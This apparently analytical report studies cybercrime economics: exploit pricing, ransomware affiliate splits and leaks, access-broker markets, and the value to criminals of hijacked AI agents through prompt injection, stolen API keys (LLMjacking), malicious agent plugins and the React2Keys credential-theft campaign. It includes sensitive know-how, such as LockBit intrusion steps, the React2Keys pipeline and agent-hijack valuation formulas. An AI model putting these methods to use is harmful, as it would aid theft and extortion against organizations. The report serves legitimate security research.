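The most direct effect is that people with AI find more flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured the model's ability to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". Ellis cites a system called CVE-Genie that reproduced 51% of recently published flaws at $2.77 each. Reproducing a flaw is easier than building a dependable exploit, but the gap between that cost and RuMarket's median price of $3,000 suggests that exploits for published flaws will lose most of their resale value.

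Prices for the most expensive exploits need not fall. Crowdfense's 2024 offers were two to three times those of 2019, and the makers of the best-defended phones are also using AI. In April 2026, before the Zero Energy results, Ellis predicted that the market would split into a few very expensive products and many cheap ones. The failures at Irregular's top level still support that forecast.

Second, exploits last for less time. As more searchers look for flaws, they rediscover the same ones more often, and some of them work for defenders. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system for finding flaws, found one in the widely used database SQLite while attackers were apparently preparing to exploit it. Attackers have also become faster. In Ellis's figures, the average time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 32 days to 5 in 2024, and for serious flaws in the devices that connect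 companies to the internet, the median time to mass exploitation was effectively zero.

Cheaper exploits may not raise an attacker's profit if they also stop working sooner. The effect depends on whether development costs fall faster than useful lives. Suppose the attacker in the invented example uses one $30,000 exploit to reach its 20,000 targets over ten months, at 2,000 a month. If AI reduces the cost of an exploit to $3,000 but each lasts only a month, the attacker needs ten, so the total cost is still $30,000 and the profit is still $120,000. If each lasts five months, the attacker needs only two, and profit rises to $144,000.

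Flaws are slow to repair, and AI has sped up repair less than the other stages of an exploit's life. According to figures in Ellis, organizations fix only about 40% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by the agency's deadline. A fix to a free software library may take months or years to reach every product that contains the library. Attackers can therefore still find many unpatched machines after a flaw becomes public.

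The third effect is on rarely used software, which Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make worth attacking. In the invented example, attacking a product with 1,000 users earns $5,000 after the new development cost, which is less than the $10,000 expected punishment. An operation that attacked twenty such products but faced that punishment only once would make $90,000.

Finding the users of an obscure product may cost more than $2 each, which would reduce this profit. But small makers are often slow to repair flaws, so exploits against their products should last longer than exploits against Chrome. Growth is therefore most likely in software with few users and little maintenance, where faster repair does the least to offset the fall in development costs.

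### Is a prompt injection a product?

A prompt injection resembles an exploit in that a criminal can develop it once and use it on many agents, but it is a poorer product in several ways. The comparison below is inference, apart from the evidence on exploits above and the NCSC's judgement that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection.

| Feature | Software exploit | Prompt injection |
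|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A seller can keep it on a server and rent out its use | The text must sit where the agent will read it, and anyone who finds it can copy it |
| Reliability | Usually works on machines with the same version and settings | May work on one run and fail on the next |
| Lifetime | Years if secret, and longer while owners delay repairs | One wording may fail after the next model update, but the weakness remains |
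| Repair | The maker corrects the code and each owner installs the correction | The model's provider can block a wording for all its customers at once |

Prompt injections are harder to advertise. A buyer of an old exploit can look up its CVE number, but a wording that fools a model has no catalogue entry unless someone reports it as a flaw in a named product. Demonstrating the injection could reveal everything the seller has to sell. But buyers who can rent the same model can try the injection a hundred times and measure its success rate. The result is only a guide, because each owner gives an agent different tools and instructions, and the attack may transfer poorly to other models.

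A provider can change a hosted model overnight, so a single successful injection could lose its value in a day, but a criminal who can keep producing new ones has a lasting business.

This suggests that sellers would rent out their injections. Like exploit kit operators, they could run the injections for customers, replace those that stop working, and charge by the week or by the hijacked agent. If model updates disable injections before customers can earn back a week's rent, sellers would do better to use the injections themselves and sell the stolen credentials or data.

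## How do ransomware gangs divide the work and the money?

Ransomware gangs usually take a share of each ransom, whereas exploit kit operators collected rent whether or not their customers made money. Taking a share means that an affiliate needs little money to start and the gang earns little until a victim pays. It also means that people who have never met must divide large sums. Leaked records from two gangs, Conti and LockBit, show how they do it.

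### From bought access to laundered ransom

Affiliates first need a way into the victim's network. Some buy it from an access broker, and others log in to a remote-access service with a stolen password. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes what LockBit affiliates do next. They collect more passwords from the first machine to gain an administrator's powers, map the network, switch off antivirus software, and delete logs and the backup copies that Windows keeps. They copy valuable files to cloud storage before running the gang's encryption program, which leaves the victim a note with contact instructions.

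The gang provides a control website, called a panel, where affiliates obtain the ransomware and chat with victims. Affiliates negotiate the ransom and read the stolen files to decide how much to demand. In LockBit's chats, some cited the victim's insurance contract, and one cited the balance on a victim's bank statements. Affiliates decrypt a few files for free to prove they can. Some offered about 20% off for payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace than bitcoin.

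Castaño and colleagues traced the bitcoin from 19 addresses where LockBit's victims had paid. In 16 cases, 19–20% of the payment went to an address that the gang apparently controlled, and the rest probably went to the affiliate. About a quarter of all the bitcoin went straight to cryptocurrency exchanges. In seven cases, the affiliate's share later joined money from many other sources at two addresses that large exchanges control.

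Other criminals use professional launderers, for whom ransomware is a small part of the business. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) puts all cryptocurrency laundering in 2025 at more than $82 billion. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. Ransoms that year came to about 1% of the $82 billion total.

Suppose a victim pays $400,000, the median payment for the third quarter of 2026 in Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Coveware helps companies respond to extortion and draws its figures from its own cases. Under LockBit's split, the gang receives $80,000 and the affiliate $320,000. If one victim in five pays and the affiliate buys access to all five at a recent average price of $439 each, access costs $2,195. If a launderer charges the affiliate 10%, a fee assumed here for illustration,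 laundering costs $32,000, almost 15 times as much as access. Access to a company that can pay $400,000 probably costs more than the average, but it would have to cost far more to become the main expense.

Splits vary from gang to gang. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) found exact splits at 17 of 32 addresses where Conti's victims had paid. Conti kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%, while its predecessor, Ryuk, most often kept 35%. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), which compares payments across gangs, found that affiliates tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms. This is probably because affiliates who can break into large companies can choose among gangs. Since a criminal can get ransomware for about $500, the gang's 20% presumably pays for the panel, the website that publishes stolen files, and a name that affiliates and victims recognize.

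### What the leaked records contain

In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher published more than 168,000 of Conti's internal messages. One manager listed 81 people in five teams, with a monthly payroll of $146,294, or about $1,800 each. Sixteen of them reverse-engineered other people's software, and four gathered intelligence from public sources. Recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and some employees did not know what their employer did and asked why it paid them in cryptocurrency.

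Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million of Conti's income and $31.2 million of its expenses, including at least $21.9 million in salaries. Much of the income belonged to affiliates. If Conti kept 20%, its share was about $15.6 million, half of what it spent. The researchers probably missed many payments, since the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis attributed $180 million to Conti in 2021 alone. Conti may also have kept a larger share when its own staff carried out the attack. Its salaries fall mostly under the fixed cost F in the profit equation, and agents can now do much of the work they paid for, such as programming and testing.

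The LockBit leak shows a gang in decline a year after police seized its servers. In May 2025, an intruder published the panel's database, which covered a little over four months. It listed 75 users, 62 of them labelled "newbie", and newcomers could join for $777. It also contained 208 negotiation chats, many with no reply from the victim. Only 19 of the payment addresses in the chats received money, 6.77 bitcoin in total. That was about $700,000 at the exchange rate Castaño and colleagues use, or $3,400 per chat. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also cites a decline in LockBit's average takings per attack, from $53,000 in the United States between 2020 and 2023 to about $5,000 in 2025.

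### A contract without a court

A gang and an affiliate cannot sue each other, and each controls something the other needs. The gang runs the payment system, so it can keep the whole ransom. The affiliate has the stolen files and can take them to another gang.

The best-known case of cheating involved the gang BlackCat, one of whose affiliates attacked the American payment processor Change Healthcare in 2024. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the affiliate, "Notchy", complained on Ramp, a Russian-language criminal forum, that BlackCat had taken a $22 million ransom and suspended Notchy's account. BlackCat's affiliates normally earned 60–90% of a ransom, which would have been $13 million to $20 million. CyberScoop's *Ransomware group behind Change Healthcare attack goes dark* reports that about 350 bitcoin was paid into a wallet linked to BlackCat and was then split equally among seven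 accounts. BlackCat announced that it was closing, and according to SOCRadar's *ALPHV’s Roller Coaster, $22 Million Ransom*, the Ramp administrator who judges such complaints accepted that the gang was running off with the money.

The victim also lost. The chief executive of Change Healthcare's parent company told Congress that he had decided to pay, but Notchy still had the files, and IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment* notes that threats to release the data continued after the payment.

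A simple condition, which is inference, describes when a gang gains by cheating:

a·X > V

Here X is the ransom in hand, a is the affiliate's share, and V is what the gang expects to earn later if it keeps its good reputation. With an affiliate share of 80%, BlackCat could keep an extra $17.6 million by not paying the affiliate. A gang earning $80,000 from each median ransom would need 220 more payments to make that much while still paying its affiliates. V falls when a gang expects to close soon, and the FBI had acted against BlackCat a few months earlier. Affiliates therefore face the greatest risk of not being paid when a ransom is unusually large or the gang is in trouble.

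Affiliates cheat as well. One victim in LockBit's chats was confused because a different gang, RansomHub, had attacked it. The affiliate explained that they had switched gangs and brought the victim's data with them. In 2021 a disgruntled Conti affiliate published the gang's training materials.

Forums partly substitute for courts, because they can judge complaints and expel people. Expulsion harms a gang that needs new affiliates. Trend Micro found that a forum ban on LockBit's leader made it harder for the gang to reassure affiliates after the police operation. Dividing the money quickly also leaves less time for either side to take everything. In seven of the 11 LockBit cases with the most common payment pattern, the gang's share moved almost as soon as the ransom arrived.

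Gangs are still vulnerable to attack by other gangs. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a group called ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the website of Cl0p, another extortion gang, in September 2026. ShinyHunters demanded money and a public apology, and threatened to raise its demands every 24 hours.

Victims have even less protection, because they cannot check whether a gang has kept its promises. Police found that LockBit had kept data after victims paid for its deletion. Some LockBit victims who paid also could not recover their files. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate group still had samples. Later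 that year, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

### What victims paid in 2025 and 2026

Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) counts about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, 8% less than the $892 million it now attributes to 2024. The drop may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

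Gangs named 50% more victims on their websites over the same period. Revenue per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%, or by a third if total revenue reaches $900 million.

Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, possibly the lowest share ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier figures as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* reports a much gentler decline, from between 25% and 35% to about 20% in late 2025. Chainalysis's sudden drop therefore calls for caution, and part of it may come from a change in which victims the company could count.

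The share of ransomware victims who pay depends heavily on who is in the sample. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from GuidePoint, a security firm that handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026. Sophos (2026), another security firm, surveyed organizations and found that almost half of those whose data attackers had encrypted had paid, close to the average of the past four years.

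| Source and period | Victims counted | Share paying | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Known attacks worldwide | 28% | Median $59,556 |
| Coveware, late 2025 | Its own cases | About 20% | Median $325,000 |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Just over 20% | Median $400,000 |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
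| Sophos (2026) | Surveyed organizations with encrypted data | 48% | Median $769,000 |

Chainalysis's median ransomware payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Jackie Koven, its head of threat intelligence, said in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* that a few very high payments were a more likely cause than a return to attacking large companies. But a few extreme payments barely move a median, so a drop in the number of small payments would explain the increase better.

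Attack counts kept rising in 2026. The security firm Check Point counted a record 2,830 claimed victims in the third quarter (Pogorelec). GuidePoint counted 2,760, and the research site Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

Sources agree less about revenue. TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026* (2026) cites the security firm Rapid7, which estimates revenue of $529.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. The growth rate implies about $378 million for the first quarter of 2025, nearly half of what Chainalysis found for that whole year. The two firms are probably measuring different things, and Chainalysis's figure has the advantage of being based on payments it has traced.

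### The falling price of access

Chainalysis reports that the average price of access fell 69%, from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. The figures come from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm. Millares (2026), in *Flashpoint*, gives the same figures, citing a report by the security firm Flashpoint that probably uses the same data. SANS, a security training organization, gives an average of about $671 for 2025, which fits the decline.

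Rapid7's reports appear to contradict this. The 2025 report gave an average asking price of just over $2,700, with nearly 40% of offers between $500 and $1,000. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* notes that the average in Rapid7's next report was about $113,000 and warns against taking the jump at face value. Rapid7 (2026) had added two forums, which supplied 429 of its 530 sale threads, and the companies on offer had an average claimed revenue of $3.2 billion. A few very high asking prices could account for much of the increase.

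Both series are compatible with a market split between cheap and expensive access. Darkweb IQ attributes the lower average price to a glut of cheap access with limited uses, produced by automation, AI tools and stolen passwords. It says tested access with administrator privileges still sells at a premium. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, about the same as in 2024, so if the average price was already falling, they must have made more sales. Ransomware gangs and affiliates took in 58 times as much, although some of the brokers' customers were other brokers.

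### Did too many attackers enter?

Cheap tools and access may have drawn in more attackers than ransom payments could support. In the simplest version, victims pay a fixed total R each year, and new attackers keep arriving until each one's income just covers their costs, k. The number of attackers is then R/k. If k halves, the number of attackers doubles and each earns half as much.

Much of the evidence fits. Total payments were flat while attacks rose, and the price of access fell. Pogorelec reports that 117 ransomware brands claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of them for the first time. Between the first quarter and the third, the top ten groups' share of victims fell from 71% to 49%. But police had broken up some large gangs, so not every new brand was run by new people.

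Entry cannot explain everything, because experienced gangs also lost paying victims. Cl0p has repeated the same kind of attack five times. It exploits a flaw in widely used business software, copies data from every organization it can reach, and demands money from each one. Coveware's account gives these estimates:

| Year and software | Organizations affected | Share paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Accellion | More than 100 | About 25% |
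| 2023, GoAnywhere | 100–150 | Nearly 20% |
| 2023, MOVEit | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| 2024, Cleo | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |
| 2025, Oracle E-Business Suite | Hundreds | Among the lowest of Cl0p's campaigns |

The MOVEit attack may have produced 50 to 75 payers, more than either earlier campaign, because it reached so many organizations. After that, even a large number of victims did not produce many payers. Cl0p was experienced and the Oracle data was sensitive, so the most plausible explanation is that companies had stopped trusting what Cl0p promised in return for payment. They also still legally had to report the theft if they paid.

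Better backups let companies refuse to buy a decryption key because they can restore the encrypted files themselves. Coveware credits backups and recovery planning for much of the overall decline. But backups can't stop a thief from publishing stolen data. Among Coveware's clients who faced only that threat, the share that paid fell from about 25% in late 2025 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, before rising slightly.

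Counting errors could exaggerate the gap between attacks and payments. Gangs invent victims or list old ones again. Investigators find some payments late and may never find those made in Monero. But for revenue per claimed attack to have held steady in 2025, victims would have had to pay about $1.34 billion, 63% more than Chainalysis has found. Its revision for 2024 added only 10%, so late discoveries alone are unlikely to explain the gap, though false claims could explain more of it.

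The arrival of new attackers and victims' refusal to pay probably reinforced each other. Low costs let attackers continue when few victims pay, and when careless newcomers break their promises, later victims have another reason to refuse. If so, agents that make attacks cheaper could increase the number of victims without increasing criminals' total earnings.

### Which of the affiliate's tasks can an agent do?

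The table is the author's assessment, based on the evidence below it and on the AISI test in which agents broke into a simulated company network.

| Task | What an agent can do now | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access | Test logins and look up the company | Knowing which broker to trust |
| Moving through the network | Most of the work, if no one is defending it | Possibly evading an alert security team |
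| Choosing files to steal | Search, sort and summarize them | Very little |
| Encrypting files and deleting backups | Run existing tools | Very little |
| Bargaining | Translate, draft messages and follow a script | Deciding when to settle and making threats believable |
| Deceiving staff in person | Prepare the story | Walking in and staying calm |
| Getting paid by the gang | Check that the money has arrived | Reputation and contacts |
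| Cash-out | Move cryptocurrency between addresses | Finding a launderer who will not steal it |

Criminals already have tools for the technical tasks. Arete (2026), a firm that responds to cyberattacks, describes an FBI alert of 13 November about ARTEX, a free program that turns plain-language instructions into intrusion commands for agents to carry out. Its makers built it for security testing, but criminals have adopted it.

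Ransom bargaining is partly routine. Castaño and colleagues sorted LockBit affiliates' messages into 24 groups and found that negotiations often followed the same sequence, from free test decryption to haggling to payment. Victims can also be easy to bargain with. Max Smeets, a ransomware researcher, told Computer Weekly that some companies admitted at the outset that they had no backups. But affiliates' styles varied widely. In Forescout's account of the same chats, one affiliate stayed cooperative despite language barriers, while another flooded employees with emails and phone calls.

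Some of the largest recent payments went to the Silent Ransom Group, whose members phoned law firms posing as IT support and in some cases went to the offices and persuaded staff to give them access to a computer. Coveware says this campaign was a main reason the average payment it recorded rose to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, when the median was only $150,000. AI agents may be able to make the phone calls, but the office visits still require a person.

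An affiliate whose AI agents handle the technical work might leave the gang and keep the fifth of the ransom that the gang takes, but it would lose the use of the gang's name and panel. So far there is no steady move in that direction. Attackers working without a gang accounted for 12% of Coveware's cases in late 2025, 17% in the second quarter of 2026 and 6% in the third.

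## What is a hijacked agent worth to a criminal?

A ransomware affiliate makes money from a break-in by extorting the victim. A criminal who takes over an agent has more ways to make money, because the agent uses computing time its owner pays for, holds credentials, can act in the owner's name, and deals with people and other agents that trust it. The table below is inference, and the evidence for each row follows.

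| Source of value | How a criminal could turn it into money | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Run AI work at the owner's expense, or resell the access | Spending caps and cheap alternatives |
| Credentials | Sell them, or use them to enter other systems | Expiry, and owners who replace stolen keys |
| Authority to act | Make payments, send messages, publish harmful software, or threaten to delete data | Permissions, human approval and reversed payments |
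| Trust | Ask customers, colleagues or other agents for money or access | Someone checks, or the first victim complains |

A thief who copies an agent's keys gets its computing time and credentials without controlling the agent. To exploit the agent's authority or the trust placed in it, a criminal usually has to control the agent, or at least the accounts it works through. Most documented cases from 2026 are thefts of keys, so there is much less evidence about the exploitation of authority and trust.

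### How criminals reach agents and their keys

Leaked keys are the simplest way in. Developers often save an agent's API keys as plain text in a configuration file. Okta, which sells login systems, reports that newer stealers search for OpenAI and Anthropic keys and for the places where common AI tools keep their settings. Okta also examined data from 5,871 infected machines, which someone had released for free on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained 24 working API keys for AI services, or about one for every 245 machines. Vendors give away such samples to attract subscribers and presumably keep their best data for paying customers, so the rate in the data they sell may be higher.

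Secrets also leak through the AI services themselves. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing decoy web addresses and credentials to widely used AI services. Strangers visited the addresses and used the decoy Amazon cloud credentials. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers, careless data handling, and resellers of AI access who read customers' prompts without permission.

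Criminals can also persuade an agent's owner to install a malicious plugin, an add-on that gives the agent new tools or instructions. In a campaign called FakeGit, criminals set up about 7,600 fraudulent projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, to spread malware. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than 800 of them posed as agent skills or as MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. The criminals wanted these fakes listed in the public directories where developers look for plugins. The number of fakes reflects the criminals' effort, but they could have reached far fewer agents.

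Prompt injection requires neither a stolen key nor an installation, only that the agent reads the criminal's text.

### Computing time

AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so anyone with a company's API key can run up its bill. The security firm Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in 2024. Sysdig estimated that a victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day, or over $100,000 with the most expensive models (Hinton, 2026, *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*). Okta lists three recent victims: a software architect with a $25,000 bill, a testing organization that lost $600,000 in AI credits, and another organization that lost nearly $1 million.

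The thief makes much less than the victim loses. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering AI access, sometimes at discounts of 70% to 90%. At those prices, the usage behind the $25,000 bill would bring in $2,500 to $7,500 if the thief sold all of it.

Criminals can also get access to a model without stealing it from a customer. Kirk describes resellers who open many fake accounts to collect the free credits that cloud companies offer new customers. One reseller, Poison Claude, collected $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service and had nearly 900 active users. Criminals can also download an open model and run it on a rented server. These alternatives limit the price of stolen access, just as cheap passwords limit what a ransomware affiliate will pay for an exploit.

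The lowest published price comes from a study by Bitsight, a security ratings company, which Pogorelec and Hinton both describe. Bitsight analysed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. A reseller called CloseRouter advertised GLM, a Chinese model, for $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% less than the $1.12 that the model's maker charges. This is weak evidence of what stolen access sells for, because anyone can download GLM and Pogorelec does not say where CloseRouter gets its capacity. A reseller might also make up for low prices by harvesting secrets from customers' prompts, as some of the resellers in Dragos's experiment could have done.

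Bitsight also found MONST3R-AI, a tool designed to run on stolen access. Its seller advertises it as an autonomous system for finding weaknesses in other people's computers. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and provides a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a claim Bitsight could not verify. Bitsight forecasts that less skilled criminals will take up such tools and that more marketplaces will sell stolen keys to run them.

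On the forums in the study, mentions of agents, MCP and prompt injection hidden in outside material rose 67%, while mentions of ransomware fell 49%. Bitsight calls keyword counts an imperfect measure and says police action and moves to closed channels may explain part of the fall. Ransomware gangs claimed a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026, so the forum counts are a poor guide to the number of attacks.

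Stolen access lowers c, the cost per target, for a criminal who uses the computing time instead of selling it. At a 90% discount, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on AISI's simulated network would cost about $17. A criminal who collects $500 from each success would then break even by succeeding once in 30 attempts instead of once in three. These figures apply only if the model cooperates, and it may not, because a stolen account normally has the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

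Some criminals look for models that owners have left open to the internet, which they can use without a key. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it complete instructions for an agent that would steal databases and credentials and install software to mine cryptocurrency. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. Interest in free computing time is therefore widespread, though a few scanning programs probably sent many of those requests.

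The main limit on this income is a spending cap, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set. Some providers also detect abuse, log the user out and remove the payment card from the account. Insurers have started to limit their losses from LLMjacking. Hinton reports that QBE would pay around $250,000 for it on a policy with $5 million of cover.

### Credentials and the React2Keys campaign

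A hijacked agent's computing time is valuable to a criminal only while the criminal has access to the agent. Its stored credentials may open databases, cloud accounts and payment systems long after the owner has locked the criminal out. In November 2026, one attacker stole credentials in bulk from web servers, including the kinds of keys that agents use.

According to *React2Keys*, a report by the security firm CloudSEK, the attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 hosts associated with more than 400 organizations. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9–19 November, which works out to about 5,000 credentials a day. CloudSEK reconstructed the campaign from the attacker's files, including a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data and a toolkit of more than 900,000 files, but did not name a culprit.

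The attacker used a flaw called React2Shell in software that many websites run on. CISA had listed the flaw as exploited since December 2025, so the campaign fits the pattern of criminals reusing old exploits while owners delay repairs. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) gives the fullest description of the process:

1. Software checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes, so a new site could join the queue of targets within minutes of going online.
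2. On each vulnerable server, the attack collected cloud and AI keys, database passwords, payment credentials and keys to cryptocurrency exchanges. In one case, a stolen credential opened a company's central store of secrets, and the attacker emptied it.
3. The software estimated what each secret was worth in money and tested the most valuable first. It tried AI keys with about ten providers.
4. The attacker ran AI work on victims' accounts using stolen logins for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more targets.
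5. The attacker also left a key on compromised servers to get back in after the owner had repaired the flaw.

The attacker used AI services for the sorting, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. Victims probably paid for at least part of it, since the attacker was already running AI work on their accounts. Fadilpašić (2026) says in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* that victims paid for most of the campaign.

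An earlier campaign in 2026 used the same flaw on a smaller scale. SecurityWeek reports at least 766 compromised systems and more than 10,000 stolen files. Cisco Talos, the security research team that uncovered the campaign, found that the operator had a panel for searching the stolen data. The React2Keys attacker reached about 25 times as many machines and used software to do the sorting that access brokers charge for.

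Each batch of stolen cloud accounts could also make the next batch cheaper to find, so c may fall as such a campaign grows.

CloudSEK provides strong evidence of what the attacker took but little evidence of what the attacker earned. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attacker as stockpiling valuable credentials. The closest thing to a cash-out is in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026), which says the attacker checked whether stolen cryptocurrency credentials could move funds.

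Stolen credentials lose their value when they expire or the owner replaces them. Okta's sample gives an idea of how quickly they expire. The table shows how many login tokens came from the infected machines and how many of those had not expired by the day of the release. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Provider | Tokens found | Not yet expired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
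| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Cursor, a programming tool | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft tokens cover all of those companies' services, not just AI. An unexpired token may also fail, for example if the owner's company accepts logins only from its own network addresses.

In *Stolen AI Tokens Are Becoming the New Cloud Skeleton Key*, Wes (2026) gives a 94% probability that, by July 2027, at least two public incidents that seriously affect companies will involve stolen AI keys or login tokens. Wes thought in September that two incidents had probably already met these criteria, so the forecast is little help in judging how fast the trade will grow.

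### Authority to act

There are few public cases of criminals using an agent's authority to act. The React2Keys attacker came close by using stolen Amazon cloud accounts' authority to get more computing time. When an account did not have access to Anthropic's models, a script filled in the application form using the victim's credentials.

The value of other kinds of authority has to be inferred. Payments are the most direct source of money, and an owner can limit them by amount, by recipient or by requiring a person's approval. A limit on each payment does little without a limit on the total. An agent that can pay invoices of up to $1,000 without approval could pay fifty false ones in an afternoon. The power to send messages is useful for fraud, and its value depends on who receives them. An agent that publishes software updates could pass malware to every customer, which might be worth more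 than anything in the owner's accounts.

To make money from the power to delete data, a criminal has to threaten the owner and collect a ransom, with all the difficulties that ransomware gangs already face.

### Trust

A hijacked agent that can't make payments can still ask other people to make them. A billing agent, for example, could write to customers from the company's real address, mention a real order and give them new bank details. The possible loss then depends on what the customers owe, not on any spending cap set for the agent. Because the customers authorize the payments themselves, the money may also be harder to recover than after a password theft.

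In the nearest documented case, in 2025, intruders used the access that companies had given Drift, a chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, to enter those companies' Salesforce databases. According to the security firm Darktrace, they then searched customer records for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data company Snowflake.

Criminals could exploit trust between agents in the same way. A purchasing agent might accept a false invoice from a supplier's hijacked agent because earlier invoices were genuine. This is still more a possibility than a known source of income. The main limit would be how quickly customers complain, since a supplier that learns of one false invoice can warn all its other customers the same day.

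### Does cash-out still limit the business?

In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue that money mules, not stolen passwords, limit bank theft. They start with Regulation E, an American rule that protects consumers from losses when someone steals their bank password. When the customer disputes a transfer and the bank reverses it, the mule has already sent the money on and bears the loss, so the thief has in effect stolen from the mule.

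In a simple version of the argument, the number of accounts a thief can empty is the smaller of two figures:

accounts emptied = min(S, m·M)

A thief with 10,000 stolen passwords and 20 money mules who handle two transfers each can empty only 40 accounts. Another 20 mules would double the thief's income, but another 10,000 passwords would add nothing. An extra password is therefore worth almost nothing, however much money is in the account.

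Whether agents weaken this argument depends on what they can move. The following comparison is inference.

The limit largely remains for bank money. An agent that pays a company's invoices can send the money, but the criminal still needs an account to receive it and someone to pass it on. Each mule might handle larger sums, because Regulation E does not cover companies and a payment from the company's own agent may look normal for longer. If banks reverse fewer transfers, mules also last longer, which raises m.

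An agent that holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, however, can send funds that no bank can recall. The thief may still pay a launderer but does not need a mule, so the scarce resource becomes agents with a lot of money in their wallets.

A thief who steals computing time doesn't need a mule either, because he can use it directly or sell it for cryptocurrency, as Kirk's resellers do. Sales are limited by how many customers will choose stolen access over free credits or an open model, and discounts of up to 90% suggest that sellers have to compete hard for them.

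The React2Keys attacker's priorities fit this pattern. ThreatRoundup describes the goal as access that could be turned into money, including cryptocurrency credentials and AI use billed to victims, neither of which requires a mule. The attacker also stockpiled other credentials, as Florêncio and Herley's argument would predict when theft is faster than cash-out, but the attacker had been working for only ten days and may not have started selling them.

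### A worked valuation

The value of a hijacked agent depends on how fast the criminal can spend and for how long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can spend up to $200 a day on AI and cloud services. The criminal resells this and keeps 25 cents per dollar, or $50 a day. The agent's login token lasts ten days. At the end of each day, there is a 20% chance that the owner notices and cuts off access. The expected value is

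V = r·S·[1 − (1 − d)^T] / d

where r is the share the criminal keeps, S now stands for the daily spending cap, d is the daily chance of detection and T is the token's lifetime in days. The criminal is certain of the first day, has an 80% chance of still having access on the second and a 64% chance on the third. Adding up all ten days gives an average of 4.46 days of use, so the agent is worth about $223.

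| What changes | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $223 |
| Cap of $100 a day instead of $200 | $112 |
| Token lasts 20 days instead of 10 | $247 |
| Token lasts 5 days | $168 |
| Token lasts 1 day | $50 |
| Detection chance of 10% a day instead of 20% | $326 |
| Detection chance of 50% a day | $100 |
| Cap of $100 a day and token lasts 1 day | $25 |

Halving the cap always halves the value, but shortening the token's lifetime matters much only if the token then expires before the owner would probably have noticed. Cutting the lifetime from 20 days to 10 costs the criminal $24, while cutting it from 10 days to 1 costs $173. If the owner has a 50% chance of noticing each day, cutting it from 10 days to 5 lowers the value by 3%.

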